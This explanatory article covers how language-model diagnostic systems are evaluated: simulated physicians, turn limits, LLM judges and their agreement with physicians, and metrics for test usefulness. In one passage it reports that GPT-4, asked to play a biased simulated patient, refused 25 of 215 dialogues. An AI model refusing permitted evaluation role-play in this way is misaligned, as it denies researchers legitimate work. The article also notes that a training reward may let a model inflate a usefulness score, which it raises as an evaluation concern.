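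When Qiu and colleagues tested complete workups, DiagGym generated every result, including those for tests the patient really had. This keeps the results in one style, but a model that reasons correctly from a faulty result can still be marked wrong. Using DiagGym may also have favoured their own diagnostic model, DiagAgent, which learned by trial and error inside it and could have adapted to patterns in its results. This can't fully explain DiagAgent's lead, because it also came first in a separate test that used real records and asked for one step at a time.

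#### Inferring results from retrieved knowledge

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGES, a simulator for pathology, where most requests are for stains that show whether a tissue sample contains a certain protein. If a requested result appears in the case report, RAGES reuses it with a confidence of 1. Otherwise, it finds the disease closest to the reference diagnosis in a knowledge base and infers the result from how that disease usually reacts to the stain, with a confidence of 0.8. The knowledge base has more than 24,000 entries on these reactions, covering 1,629 diseases. If there is no suitable entry, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, supplies an answer from its general knowledge with a confidence of 0.6. RAGES then drops some low-confidence results at random to imitate tests that fail.

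The researchers measured how often the results were correct for the diagnosis. The full method scored 84.8%, compared with 80.2% for a version without the case report's results or the knowledge base. On the English cases, the score was 86.4% with or without the knowledge base. About 15% of the full method's results were wrong, according to a measure that depends on a judge. The confidence levels record where a result came from, and nobody has shown that results labelled 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

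RAGES has no entries for blood tests, so an evaluator would need a new knowledge base to use it for the woman's TSH. Even then, a table of findings in bowel cancer might well leave out the thyroid, and the language model would then supply the result with a confidence of 0.6. If RAGES dropped that result, the original problem would return in a weaker form, because RAGES never drops results taken from the case report, so a missing reply shows that the report didn't contain the test.

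#### Choosing between them

| Method | Likely reply to the TSH request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Say "not available" | No result | Suggests that the thyroid is the wrong path |
| Invent a consistent result | Normal | Nobody can check it, and it may be too tidy |
| Generate it with a trained model | Usually normal, sometimes raised | Reflects the patients in the training records |
| Infer it from retrieved knowledge | Normal, or no result if dropped | Needs a knowledge base that covers the test |

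For a benchmark of a few hundred cases, a fifth approach may be better than any of these. The evaluators run several models, collect the test requests that the files don't cover, and ask a doctor to write one plausible result for each common request. They add these results to the files, so every later model gets the same reply, and use a language model only for the rare requests. The doctor could easily write the woman's TSH result but would have to think carefully about her CT scan.

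Whichever method they choose, evaluators should log which replies came from the file and publish the proportion. They can also score the models twice, once with invented results for tests missing from the file and once with the reply "not available". If the models rank differently, the ranking depends on the simulator.

### What the Gatekeeper review can miss

Nori and colleagues checked the Gatekeeper by asking a panel of physicians to review 508 of its replies, some real and some synthetic. The reviewers looked for clues that gave away the diagnosis, findings from tests nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the result, and pathognomonic findings released too early. They flagged eight replies (1.6%) as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

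Finding no leaks in 508 replies is good evidence that single replies rarely leak the diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence about whole cases, because each case involves many replies. If 0.6% of all replies leaked the diagnosis, a sample of 508 would still contain no leak about 5% of the time. The physicians who took part in SDBench made about 14 requests per case, and at that leak rate about 8% of cases with 14 replies would contain at least one leak (1 − 0.994¹⁴). The true figure is probably much lower, but the review can't rule out 8%.

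Reading replies one at a time can also hide a pattern across them. If the Gatekeeper nearly always invents normal results, while most results in the published cases are abnormal, a model could treat any abnormal finding as a sign that it is on the right track, even if each reply seems acceptable on its own. To check for this, evaluators can show a person or a model a mixture of real and invented results and ask which are which. If the guesses are much better than chance, the invented results are recognisable.

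Nori and colleagues mostly list errors in which the simulated clinician releases too much. Their list doesn't include results that are false, incomplete or inconsistent with an earlier reply, and a reviewer can't spot a contradiction without reading the whole case. The 508 replies also mix findings copied from the case file with invented ones, so the error rate for invented findings alone could be several times higher than 1.6% if most of the sample was copied. A stronger check would sample complete dialogues, report the two kinds of reply separately and include refusals, since wrongly rejecting a reasonable request also deprives the diagnosing model of a finding.

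Other researchers may be able to run these checks on SDBench itself, since 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that Microsoft plans to release its evaluation code to researchers.

### Rules that move the score

A model's score also depends on how many requests it may make, how it may group them and who plays the patient. Schmidgall and colleagues varied several of these rules in AgentClinic. Their paper appeared in a journal in April 2026, but its main experiments on these rules used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The results therefore show that such rules can affect scores, but not how much they affect them now.

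#### Turn limits

In AgentClinic, the model under test usually had 20 interactions. Each consisted of one message from the model and one reply, and ordering a test used up an interaction just as a question did. After the last one, the model had to give a diagnosis. The researchers then changed the limit for GPT-4 on cases adapted from licensing exam questions:

| Interactions allowed | Accuracy |
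|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 38% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 25 | 48% |
| 30 | 43% |

Halving the interaction limit from 20 to 10 halved GPT-4's score, partly because the model sometimes gave no diagnosis when it had few interactions. The score therefore reflects poor planning as well as missing information. Evaluators can distinguish the two by counting cases with no diagnosis separately from wrong diagnoses, and by telling the model how many interactions remain.

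The decline above 20 is harder to interpret. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the model had difficulty processing the longer conversation. With about 215 cases, the drop from 52% to 48% could easily be chance, and the drop to 43% is near the limit of what chance could produce. Newer models can handle much longer texts, so they may well not show this decline.

More recent evaluations suggest that many models stop long before any such limit. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on hospital cases, DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 2.5 turns before it diagnosed, and DiagAgent averaged 6.7. SDBench set no limit on the length of a physician's session or the number of tests, and it discourages excess by pricing the workup. That seems the better design for seeing when a model chooses to stop, because a low limit can force it to stop sooner.

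#### Several tests in one turn

A limit on turns is hard to interpret without knowing how much a model can do in each turn. SDBench lets a model order several tests or ask several questions in one turn, but not both. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system, chooses up to three tests per round. With a limit of 20 turns, a model that orders three tests per turn could get 60 results, compared with 20 for a model that orders one per turn.

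Grouping also changes the task, because a model that orders the woman's blood count, ferritin, TSH and chest X-ray together can't use the anaemia to decide that the X-ray is unnecessary. It uses fewer turns and more tests. Doctors often group tests, because one blood sample serves many tests and patients don't want to come back four times. To compare models, evaluators should therefore limit or count individual tests and report the number of turns separately.

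Requiring models to request images made less difference. On 120 image-based cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schmidgall and colleagues gave four models the image at the start, then repeated the test with the image available only on request. Each model scored about 2 points lower when it had to request the image.

#### Changing the simulated patient

Schmidgall and colleagues also kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed the model that played the patient. Accuracy was 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open model. The dialogues suggest that GPT-4 may have helped by giving the doctor more information. Asked about recent infections, it mentioned two colds and a stomach bug, while GPT-3.5, asked about muscle cramps, repeated the question back as a denial. But differences of 4 to 6 points on about 215 cases could be due to chance, and with GPT-3.5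 as the doctor, changing the patient model made almost no difference (38% against 37%).

The researchers also considered whether a model does better when the patient is a copy of itself, since language models can recognise and favour their own text. Their results don't show whether this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to use one of the models being tested as the patient. They recommend testing each model with several patient simulators. If the budget allows only one, every model should face the same version of it, with the same prompt.

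The doctor's accuracy can depend on the simulated patient's instructions as well as the model playing the patient. When the researchers instructed the patient to show cognitive biases, such as being convinced of a self-diagnosis from the internet, GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor fell from 52% to 48%. This may understate the effect, because the models did not always follow the instructions. In one set of 215 dialogues about gender bias, GPT-4 refused 25 times. SDBench avoids this problem by having the Gatekeeper answer questions about history in clinical language, like that of a medical record. This makes the replies more uniform, but SDBench therefore doesn't test whether a model can turn a patient's own words into medical findings.

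## Judging whether the final diagnosis is correct

A full-process evaluation ends with a diagnosis in the model's own words, so a judge has to decide whether it means the same as the reference diagnosis. This is harder than marking a multiple-choice exam, where a computer only has to check which letter the model picked.

### Why comparing the words fails

A program that accepts only identical text rejects correct answers that use a different name for the same disease, such as "Hodgkin's disease" for "Hodgkin lymphoma". In the case of the woman with a bump on her lip, the reference diagnosis was "schwannoma" and DxDirector-7B answered "schwannoma (neurilemmoma)", which adds only a synonym.

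A looser program might accept any answer that appears inside the reference diagnosis. For the invented woman, the reference is "adenocarcinoma of the ascending colon with iron-deficiency anaemia". The program would accept "iron-deficiency anaemia", which omits the cancer, and wrongly reject "colon cancer" because that phrase doesn't appear in the reference.

Hospitals also label each diagnosis with a standard code for billing, and some researchers compare groups of related codes instead of words. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, describe two problems with this method. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes without complications fall into the same group, although confusing them is a serious error. Early chronic kidney disease falls into different groups depending on whether it is recorded as caused by high blood pressure, which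 a model may have no way of knowing.

The judge therefore has to understand some medicine. A physician can judge a few hundred answers, but Xu and colleagues tested eleven models on 26,018 cases, which requires about 286,000 verdicts. Most large evaluations use a language model as the judge instead.

### Two kinds of judge

Xu and colleagues instruct every model to finish with the words "So the final answer is", and a program extracts the short diagnosis that follows. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, is given instructions and examples and decides, yes or no, whether this diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis.

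Nori and colleagues use a graded judge for SDBench. OpenAI's o3 compares the two diagnoses on the disease itself, its cause, its site in the body, how specific the answer is and whether it is complete. Physicians wrote the scoring rules, or rubric:

| Score | Meaning | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific version with nothing unrelated added | Yes |
| 4 | The right disease, with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong | Yes |
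| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error in cause, site or type, or with an unrelated diagnosis added | No |
| 2 | A superficial likeness, such as a symptom without its cause | No |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on it would probably harm the patient | No |

The researchers set the cutoff for a correct diagnosis at 4 because a patient's treatment would hardly change above that score. For example, one physician might call a heart infection "bacterial endocarditis" and another might call it "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" but treat it the same way.

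Three answers to the invented case would probably fare as follows:

| Answer | Yes-or-no judge | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| "Iron-deficiency anaemia" | No, unless the shared words mislead it | 2, because it names an effect of the disease without the cause |
| "Colon cancer" | Yes | 4, because it finds the disease but omits the cell type, the exact site and the anaemia |
| "Adenocarcinoma of the ascending colon with iron-deficiency anaemia" | Yes | 5 |

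"Colon cancer" is the only difficult one to score. A strict judge might give it 3, since surgeons remove a different part of the bowel for a tumour on the left side. But the answer omits the site rather than getting it wrong, and the woman would still have scans and probably surgery. "Cancer of the descending colon" would earn a 3 because it puts the tumour on the wrong side. So would "colon cancer and an underactive thyroid", because it adds an unrelated disease. Marking down unrelated additions stops a model from raising its score by naming several diseases.

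The two judges will often agree, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close an answer was to the cutoff. One of Xu and colleagues' cases falls very near it. The reference diagnosis for the woman with weak legs is Duchenne muscular dystrophy in a "manifesting carrier", a woman with one faulty copy of the gene who has symptoms. DxDirector-7B answered "Duchenne muscular dystrophy". That identifies the right gene, but the unqualified name normally means a severe disease of boys, with a much worse outlook. A physician could defend either a 3 or a 4. With graded scores, evaluators can count the answers at 3 and 4 and check whether moving the cutoff changes the ranking.

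The o3 judge also receives the full case file, so it can check whether a detail the diagnosing model added fits the patient. GPT-4o-mini compares two short phrases, which costs less and gives it less text to misinterpret.

Xu and colleagues calculated the 0-to-10 scores on their 160 hospital cases by averaging ratings from two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which were also among the models being tested. Any bias towards their own answers would have hurt DxDirector-7B, so it can't explain why that model came first, but it could have distorted the order of the others.

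### Measuring agreement with physicians

To check the SDBench judge, Nori and colleagues had in-house physicians grade two diagnoses for each of the 56 cases in the hidden set, one from their most accurate system and one from a physician who had taken the test. They reduced all grades to "correct" or "incorrect" and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, between the judge and the in-house physicians. Kappa was 0.70 for the model's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones.

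Luck matters because simple agreement can flatter a useless judge. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the physicians on 90% of its answers. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each gave its usual share of "correct" verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

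The judge and the physicians disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses. If each diagnosis had one physician verdict, the two kappas fit only one split of the five: three disagreements on the model's diagnoses and two on the human ones. These counts for the model's 56 diagnoses would produce the published figure:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 49 | 0 |
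| Judge: incorrect | 3 | 4 |

The observed agreement is 53 of 56, or 94.6%. The physicians accept 52 answers and the judge accepts 49, so chance agreement is (52/56 × 49/56) + (4/56 × 7/56), or 82.1%. Kappa is (0.946 − 0.821) / (1 − 0.821), which is 0.70.

For the human diagnoses, agreement is 54 out of 56 (96.4%), only one case better, but kappa rises to 0.87. Most of the rise comes from chance agreement falling to about 73%, because the physicians' answers were more evenly split between right and wrong. The lower kappa for model answers is therefore weak evidence that the judge handles them worse.

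Both figures are in the usual range. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used language models as judges. Across the ten studies it compared on kappa, values ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The lowest kappa came from a study with 80% simple agreement, so the percentage alone would have made that judge look better.

Physicians also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can do. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physician scores from earlier studies. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* conference cases, two physicians scoring the same answer from 0 to 5 were within one point 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. The SDBench judge's kappa is close to this, but a kappa for graded scores is only loosely comparable with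 one for yes-or-no verdicts.

Nori and colleagues' check found five disagreements, too few to measure the judge's error rate precisely. It also used model answers only from their best system, and a weaker model would probably give more half-right answers, which are the hardest to judge. The evidence is still better than for GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the DxDirector-7B study, because Xu and colleagues report no comparison between that judge and physicians.

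### When the judge is stricter with one side

In four of the five SDBench disagreements, the physicians thought the judge was too strict. A judge that is equally strict with everyone it grades lowers every score without changing the ranking, but one that is stricter with some than with others can make equally accurate diagnosticians score differently.

Suppose a model and a group of physicians each diagnose 50 of 100 cases correctly. The model writes detailed diagnoses, and the judge accepts 48 of its correct answers. The physicians type short notes such as "colon ca", and the judge accepts only 40 of theirs. The model scores 8 points higher even though both are equally accurate. A single kappa for all 200 answers could look acceptable and hide this difference, so it was useful to check the two groups separately.

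The counts that fit the SDBench kappas allow a small imbalance against either the model or the physicians. The judge could have lowered the model's total by as many as three correct answers while leaving the physicians' total unchanged, or lowered the model's by one and the physicians' by two. Neither imbalance would matter much if the two sides were far apart, but three cases out of 56 is more than 5 percentage points, enough to reverse the result of a close comparison.

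Strictness also depends on the judge and the task. Buckley and colleagues had three commercial models apply the published scoring rules to answers that physicians had already scored. On the conference cases, the physicians gave an average of 88% of the maximum score, GPT-5 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 4.6 71%. Claude was the strictest there, but on real emergency cases it was more generous than the physicians (82% against 78%). A judge that has passed a check on one set of cases therefore needs to be checked again on a new set.

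Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work for a company that makes diagnostic AI, had models list the diagnoses of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV hospital records. A judge then decided which of each patient's recorded diagnoses the model had found, leaving out those nobody could have inferred from the data.

| Judge | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3–99.5% | 98.7% |
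| GPT-4.1 | 93.0% | 96.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo was too generous as a judge. It once gave a model credit for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, because the model had mentioned heart failure, which can cause it. Nearly every model scored above 98%, so small quirks in the judging could determine their ranking. GPT-4.1 was stricter, and the researchers considered it closer to what they had intended in their instructions.

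A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. Li and colleagues warn that related models can share blind spots, so a judge may miss errors that are common in its own family. This could affect the DxDirector-7B study, where an OpenAI model judged three other OpenAI models. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference when GPT-5, Gemini and Claude scored their own and each other's answers on four tasks. The risk is probably smaller when the judge has a reference diagnosis to compare with, because it relies less on its own medical knowledge.

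### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

Evaluators can estimate how far the judge's mistakes have moved a score if they know two rates: the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. The observed accuracy is made up of both kinds of accepted answer:

observed = true × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − true) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Rearranging this gives the true accuracy:

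true = (observed − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a judge accepts 40% of a model's diagnoses overall, including 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The model's true accuracy is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 35%. In 1,000 cases, the model is right in 353, and the judge accepts 335 of those plus 65 of the 647 wrong answers, for a total of 400.

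This judge rejects few right answers, but the model gives so many wrong ones that accepting a tenth of them raises its score overall. A strong model gives few wrong answers for the judge to accept by mistake, so its score falls, and a true accuracy of 80% would appear as 78%. With these error rates, the judge inflates scores below about 67% and lowers scores above it. It also shrinks the gap between any two models' scores by 15%.

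The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two rates. If physicians check 50 wrong answers and find that the judge accepted five, the estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. Across that range, the corrected accuracy in the example falls from about 40% to 26%. Evaluators need to check a few hundred wrong answers to narrow it. If they suspect that the judge is stricter with some models than with others, they need separate rates for each model.

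Buckley and colleagues publish a procedure for validating a judge, which can be adapted to supply these rates:

1. Have physicians score 50 to 100 answers from both weak and strong models, with at least two physicians scoring each answer. If nearly all the answers are good, the sample reveals little about how the judge treats bad ones.
2. Compare the judge's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other.
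3. Look at the two kinds of mistake separately, and test whether the judge prefers longer answers, answers written by AI, or answers from its own family.
4. If the judge falls short, train it on the physicians' scores, using different cases for training and testing.
5. Publish the judge's exact version, its instructions and its agreement with the physicians.

Adding scored examples to the judge's instructions, as Xu and colleagues did, is simpler than the fourth step but may not work as well. When Buckley and colleagues gave five physician-scored examples to an open model, Qwen3-32B, its agreement with physicians didn't reliably improve, and on one task it fell from 76% to 67%. Training the same model on a small set of scored answers raised its agreement on the conference cases from 82% to 92%, the same as between physicians. But a judge trained this way also learns the physicians' scoring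 habits, so if they were too lenient, it will be too.

Evaluators who also use a judge to score reasoning or safety need to check the judge separately on each. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Letting the judge answer "unsure" and passing those cases to a physician may also help, although *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) leaves open whether judges can identify cases where they lack the basis for a verdict.

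### DxDirector-7B's accuracy

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DxDirector-7B had the highest accuracy on all four public sets. On three of them, Xu and colleagues compare it with these commercial models:

| Cases | DxDirector-7B | Comparator | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences | 38.4% | GPT-4o, 30.8% | 7.6 |
| Rare diseases (RareArena) | 36.23% | o3-mini, 32.96% | 3.27 |
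| Hospital cases (ClinicalBench) | 63.46% | DeepSeek-V3, 46.66% | 16.8 |

On the licensing exam questions it scored 50.88%, which was 11.85 points above MedFound-176B, a medical model about 25 times its size.

The smaller the lead, the more easily errors by the judge could explain it. On the rare diseases, roughly two thirds of the answers were wrong. If GPT-4o-mini had accepted 15% of DxDirector-7B's wrong answers but only 10% of o3-mini's, that difference would account for the whole lead. On the hospital cases, the two acceptance rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points, which seems unlikely because the judge sees only a short diagnosis from each model. Checking whether the gaps could be due to chance requires a separate statistical test.

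The hospital result is the most impressive. DxDirector-7B came first in 14 of 17 departments, with its largest leads in neurosurgery (40 points) and oncology (about 31 points). The exceptions were dermatology, plastic surgery and psychiatry. Xu and colleagues point out that doctors in these departments depend heavily on seeing and talking to the patient. Text records preserve little of that, so they may be a poor way to test any language model in these departments.

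Medical training alone did not help the competing models much. On the hospital cases, the general-purpose Llama-3-70B scored 38.86%, ahead of the medical models MedFound-176B (35.76%) and OpenBioLLM-70B (32.86%). Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that step-by-step reasoning matters more than training on medical text. They may be right, but DxDirector-7B's training on similar rewritten cases could also explain its lead.

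All the commercial comparators date from 2024 and early 2025, with GPT-4o released in May 2024, DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025. DxDirector-7B's lead over them was notable for such a small model, but it doesn't show how the model would compare with those of late 2026. That comparison would require running the newer models on the same cases, with the same simulated physician and judge.

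### First answer or top five

All these scores are based on a single final diagnosis. Many other studies ask for a ranked list and count the case as correct if the right disease appears in the first three, five or ten places. Researchers call these measures top-three, top-five and top-ten accuracy. Top-one accuracy counts only the first answer.

Suppose a model lists coeliac disease, a bleeding stomach ulcer and colon cancer, in that order, for the invented woman. It fails on top-one accuracy but passes on top-five. The list would help a doctor who meant to investigate every item, but a patient treated for the first item would get the wrong treatment.

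Scores for the first answer and for the whole list can differ widely. Sarvari and Al-fagih recount a 2023 test of GPT-4 on 70 conference cases, in which the model listed the right diagnosis in 45 cases (64%) but ranked it first in only 27 (39%). Buckley and colleagues found a wider gap when they showed GPT-5 at most about the first 40 words of 50 recent conference cases. The right diagnosis was among its top ten in 42% of cases, its top three in 14%, and its first answer in 12%. With so little information, much of the top-ten score must reflect knowledge of which diseases tend to appear in such cases. A full-process evaluation that used top-ten scoring would therefore credit a model for guesses it could make before requesting any information.

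Longer lists also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong diagnosis. If it accepts 10% of wrong diagnoses and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one item from a list of five wrong ones about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The real figure may be lower, because its errors on similar diagnoses are probably correlated.

A good judge can keep this problem small. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study, GPT-5.1 found the position of a diagnosis in a list, among other tasks. A clinician checked the results and found recall of at least 0.96 and precision of at least 0.95 on every task. Recall is the share of true matches that the judge finds, and precision is the share of its claimed matches that are true. Precision depends on how many of the answers were right, so a judge with the same error rates would have lower precision when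 scoring a weaker model. Publishing the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts would be more useful for correcting a score.

In a full-process evaluation, the model has to decide when it knows enough to commit to a diagnosis, so the main score should be based on its first answer. Evaluators who also want a top-five score can ask for the list at the same point, after the model's last request, and report that score separately.

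## Measuring whether the requested tests were useful

To score a model's test requests as well as its diagnosis, evaluators have to decide what makes a request useful. The easiest method is to count a request as useful if the case report by the patient's doctors mentions it.

### The useful share of requests

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DxDirector*, the journal version of the DxDirector-7B study, build a score on this idea and call it "effectiveness of clinical operations". A plainer name is the useful share of requests. The calculation has three steps:

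1. GPT-4o takes each request that the model made to the simulated physician and checks whether the specialists' case report mentions it. If it does, the request counts as useful.
2. For each case, the evaluators divide the number of useful requests by the number of all requests.
3. They average these shares over all the cases.

As a formula, with N cases:

useful share = (1/N) × sum over all cases of (useful requests / all requests)

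DxDirector-7B scored between 97% and 98% on the rare diseases, the journal conference cases and the hospital cases, and every competing model scored lower. General-purpose models beat medical ones on the conference cases but did worse on the rare diseases. Xu and colleagues conclude that both reasoning and specialised knowledge help a model choose its requests. DxDirector-7B made about three requests per case, so roughly one request for every 11 to 17 patients fell outside the case report.

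### Three models and one patient

The invented woman's file contains five tests: a blood count, ferritin, an ECG, a chest X-ray and a colonoscopy with biopsy. Suppose three models request tests for her. Model B requests some that are not in her file, including a thyroid test and a CT angiogram of the lungs, a scan with injected dye that shows blood clots. The last column gives test recall, the share of the tests in the file that the model requested.

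| Model | Requests | Diagnosis | Useful share | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood count, ferritin, colonoscopy | Bowel cancer | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| B | The same three, plus chest X-ray, thyroid test and lung CT angiogram | Bowel cancer | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| C | Blood count | Iron-deficiency anaemia | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Model C missed the cancer but still ties with model A for the best useful share. A model that requests few tests has few chances to request one outside the report, and the first tests in any workup are the ones nearly every doctor orders. The useful share therefore needs to be reported with either test recall or accuracy, to catch a model that stops too soon.

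Model B gets credit for requesting the chest X-ray, although the result was normal and did not help find the cancer. The credit may be fair, but B would get it for requesting any test the patient's doctors had ordered, even a pointless head scan.

The rule counts both the thyroid test and the CT angiogram as waste because it checks only whether the first doctors ordered each test. The thyroid test was a reasonable request, but the angiogram is harder to defend because it exposes the patient to radiation and dye, and nothing in her story points to a clot.

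### High scores on wrong diagnoses

Xu and colleagues describe the measure as the proportion of requests that are truly useful for an accurate diagnosis. On the rare diseases, DxDirector-7B diagnosed only 36.23% of cases correctly. Even if every one of its requests in those cases was useful, an overall share of 97% means that its requests averaged about 95% in the cases it got wrong:

(0.97 − 0.3623 × 1) / (1 − 0.3623) ≈ 0.95

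Those requests matched the report but did not lead to the right answer. The score measures whether a test appears in the report, which is a weaker standard than whether it was useful for the diagnosis.

The patient file comes from the same report, so the simulated physician usually can't answer a request for something the report leaves out. In practice, the useful share is close to the share of requests that get an answer, and a model can raise it by changing how it asks. For example, in the transcripts that Xu and colleagues print for the woman with weak legs, GPT-4o asked how long she had been weak and learned that it was six years. It then asked whether she had other symptoms, such as numbness or tingling, and was told that the information did not mention this. Only the first request counts as useful, but the second was also a good question, because numbness points to a disease of the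 nerves and its absence to one of the muscles.

DxDirector-7B asked the same simulated physician for the patient's "key symptoms" and received her muscle strength, her IQ and a blood enzyme level in one reply. A question that broad nearly always matches something in the file. The model later asked what a muscle biopsy had found. The reply listed strength grades, the enzyme level, a gene test and electrical readings from the muscles. None of these comes from a biopsy, so the file probably held no biopsy result. A strict judge would mark the biopsy request as useless, but a lenient one might accept it because the reply contained many relevant findings.

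Evaluators also have to define what counts as one request. Another model in the same comparison put four numbered questions into a single message. Three got at least a partial answer and one got none. The model's share of useful requests is 100% if the message counts as one request and 75% if it counts as four. Splitting every message into single questions before scoring removes this ambiguity, and a rule against vague requests, like the Gatekeeper's, removes most of the advantage of broad ones.

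DxDirector-7B's training also favours it on this measure. In the last training stage, a correct diagnosis earned a reward of 10 divided by the number of requests to the physician, and a wrong one earned nothing. This taught the model to make few requests, which limits it to the safest ones. In an earlier stage, it learned from example workups that GPT-4o had written with access to the whole patient file, so the requests in them were ones the file could answer. As with accuracy, part of its lead probably comes from practice that the competing models lacked.

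### Averaging, pooling and cases without requests

The proportion of useful requests can be averaged across patients or calculated from all requests pooled together, and the two methods can give quite different results. Suppose a model makes one request for one patient, which is useful, and ten for another, of which five are useful. Averaging the two patients' proportions gives 75%, while pooling the requests gives 6 out of 11, or about 55%.

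- Averaging per case gives (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%.
- Pooling all the requests gives 6 of 11, or about 55%.

Xu and colleagues average per case, so each patient counts equally. Pooling all requests instead gives more weight to patients with long workups. The average measures how well the model chooses tests for a typical patient, while the pooled figure is the fraction of all ordered tests that were in the record. A hospital manager concerned about the laboratory's workload would want the pooled figure. If it is much lower than the average, the model wastes requests mainly in its longest workups. Determining whether the gap between two models is larger than chance would produce requires a separate statistical test.

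If a model diagnoses immediately, it makes no requests, and its share for that case is 0 divided by 0, which has no value. The published definition gives no rule for this. (The training reward has the same gap, since it divides by the number of requests.) The choice matters for any model that tends to diagnose at once. Suppose a model makes no request in 20 of 100 cases and averages 90% in the other 80:

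| Treatment of the 20 cases | Useful share |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% |
| Count them as 0% | 72% |
| Count them as 100% | 92% |

When a model orders no tests, the percentage of its tests that were useful is undefined. Scoring these cases as 100% rewards guessing, while scoring them as 0% penalises a model that recognised an obvious disease. Leaving them out is the most defensible choice, provided that the evaluators publish how many there were.

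### The case for the simple rule

Xu and colleagues argue that the rule is simple to automate because checking whether a text mentions a test resembles information extraction, which language models do well. They make the same argument for the simulated physician, which looks up facts in the record, and support it with an audit that put the physician's accuracy at 99.45%. The usefulness check requires a little more judgement, as the biopsy request shows, and GPT-4o judged both its own requests and its competitors'.

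The rule's great advantage is that it works at scale. The three datasets contain 24,745 cases, so evaluating DxDirector-7B at three requests per case takes about 74,000 verdicts. Evaluating a model that makes ten requests per case takes nearly 250,000.

Doctors who write up a case tend to leave out tests that added nothing, so a match with a published case report is stronger evidence that a test was relevant than a match with a raw hospital record. The workup in the report also led to the reference diagnosis, so a model that follows it is using an approach that worked.

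Sensible tests that are missing from the file hurt every model equally only if all the models request such tests equally often. A model that considers more alternatives will request more tests that the first doctors never thought of, which will lower its score. Random errors in the score average out over thousands of cases, but this bias doesn't.

### Other ways to score a request

Evaluators have developed several other measures. They differ mainly in the standard they compare a request with, so each answers its own question.

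| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Useful share, or precision | How much of what the model requested is in the record? |
| Test recall | How much of the recorded workup did the model request? |
| Hit ratio | Is the model's next test one that the doctors went on to do? |
| Physician-written criteria | Did the model do what physicians consider essential for this patient? |
| Agreement with guidelines | Do specialists recommend this test for patients in this situation? |
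| Step-by-step probing | Did the new finding bring this model closer to the right diagnosis? |
| Expected value of information | Was the test worth ordering, before anyone knew the result? |

#### Matching the hospital's workup

Precision is the share of a model's requests that appear in a reference workup, so the useful share is precision with a case report as the reference. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are:

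F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model A's F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6, or 75%. Model B's is 73% and model C's is 33%. Unlike the useful share, F1 separates C from A. But it penalizes B equally for the thyroid test and the CT angiogram, and it lowers A's score for skipping an ECG that the patient didn't need for the diagnosis.

Qiu and colleagues calculate all three numbers for complete workups, using a reference workup that physicians curated from each patient's record. They also measure the choice of one test at a time, with a score called the hit ratio:

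1. The model receives the opening and the real findings up to some point in the record.
2. It must name one more test. It can't choose to diagnose instead.
3. GPT-4o checks whether that test appears anywhere in the rest of the reference workup. If it does, the model scores a hit.
4. The evaluators repeat this at every point in the record and divide the hits by the number of attempts.

For the invented woman, a model might name the blood count first, ferritin second, and the colonoscopy at each of the three remaining points. It would score five hits out of five without naming the ECG or the chest X-ray. Each model sees the real findings whatever it asked for, so a bad choice doesn't affect the next one, and every model faces identical situations. However, the hit ratio doesn't measure whether a model stops at the right time.

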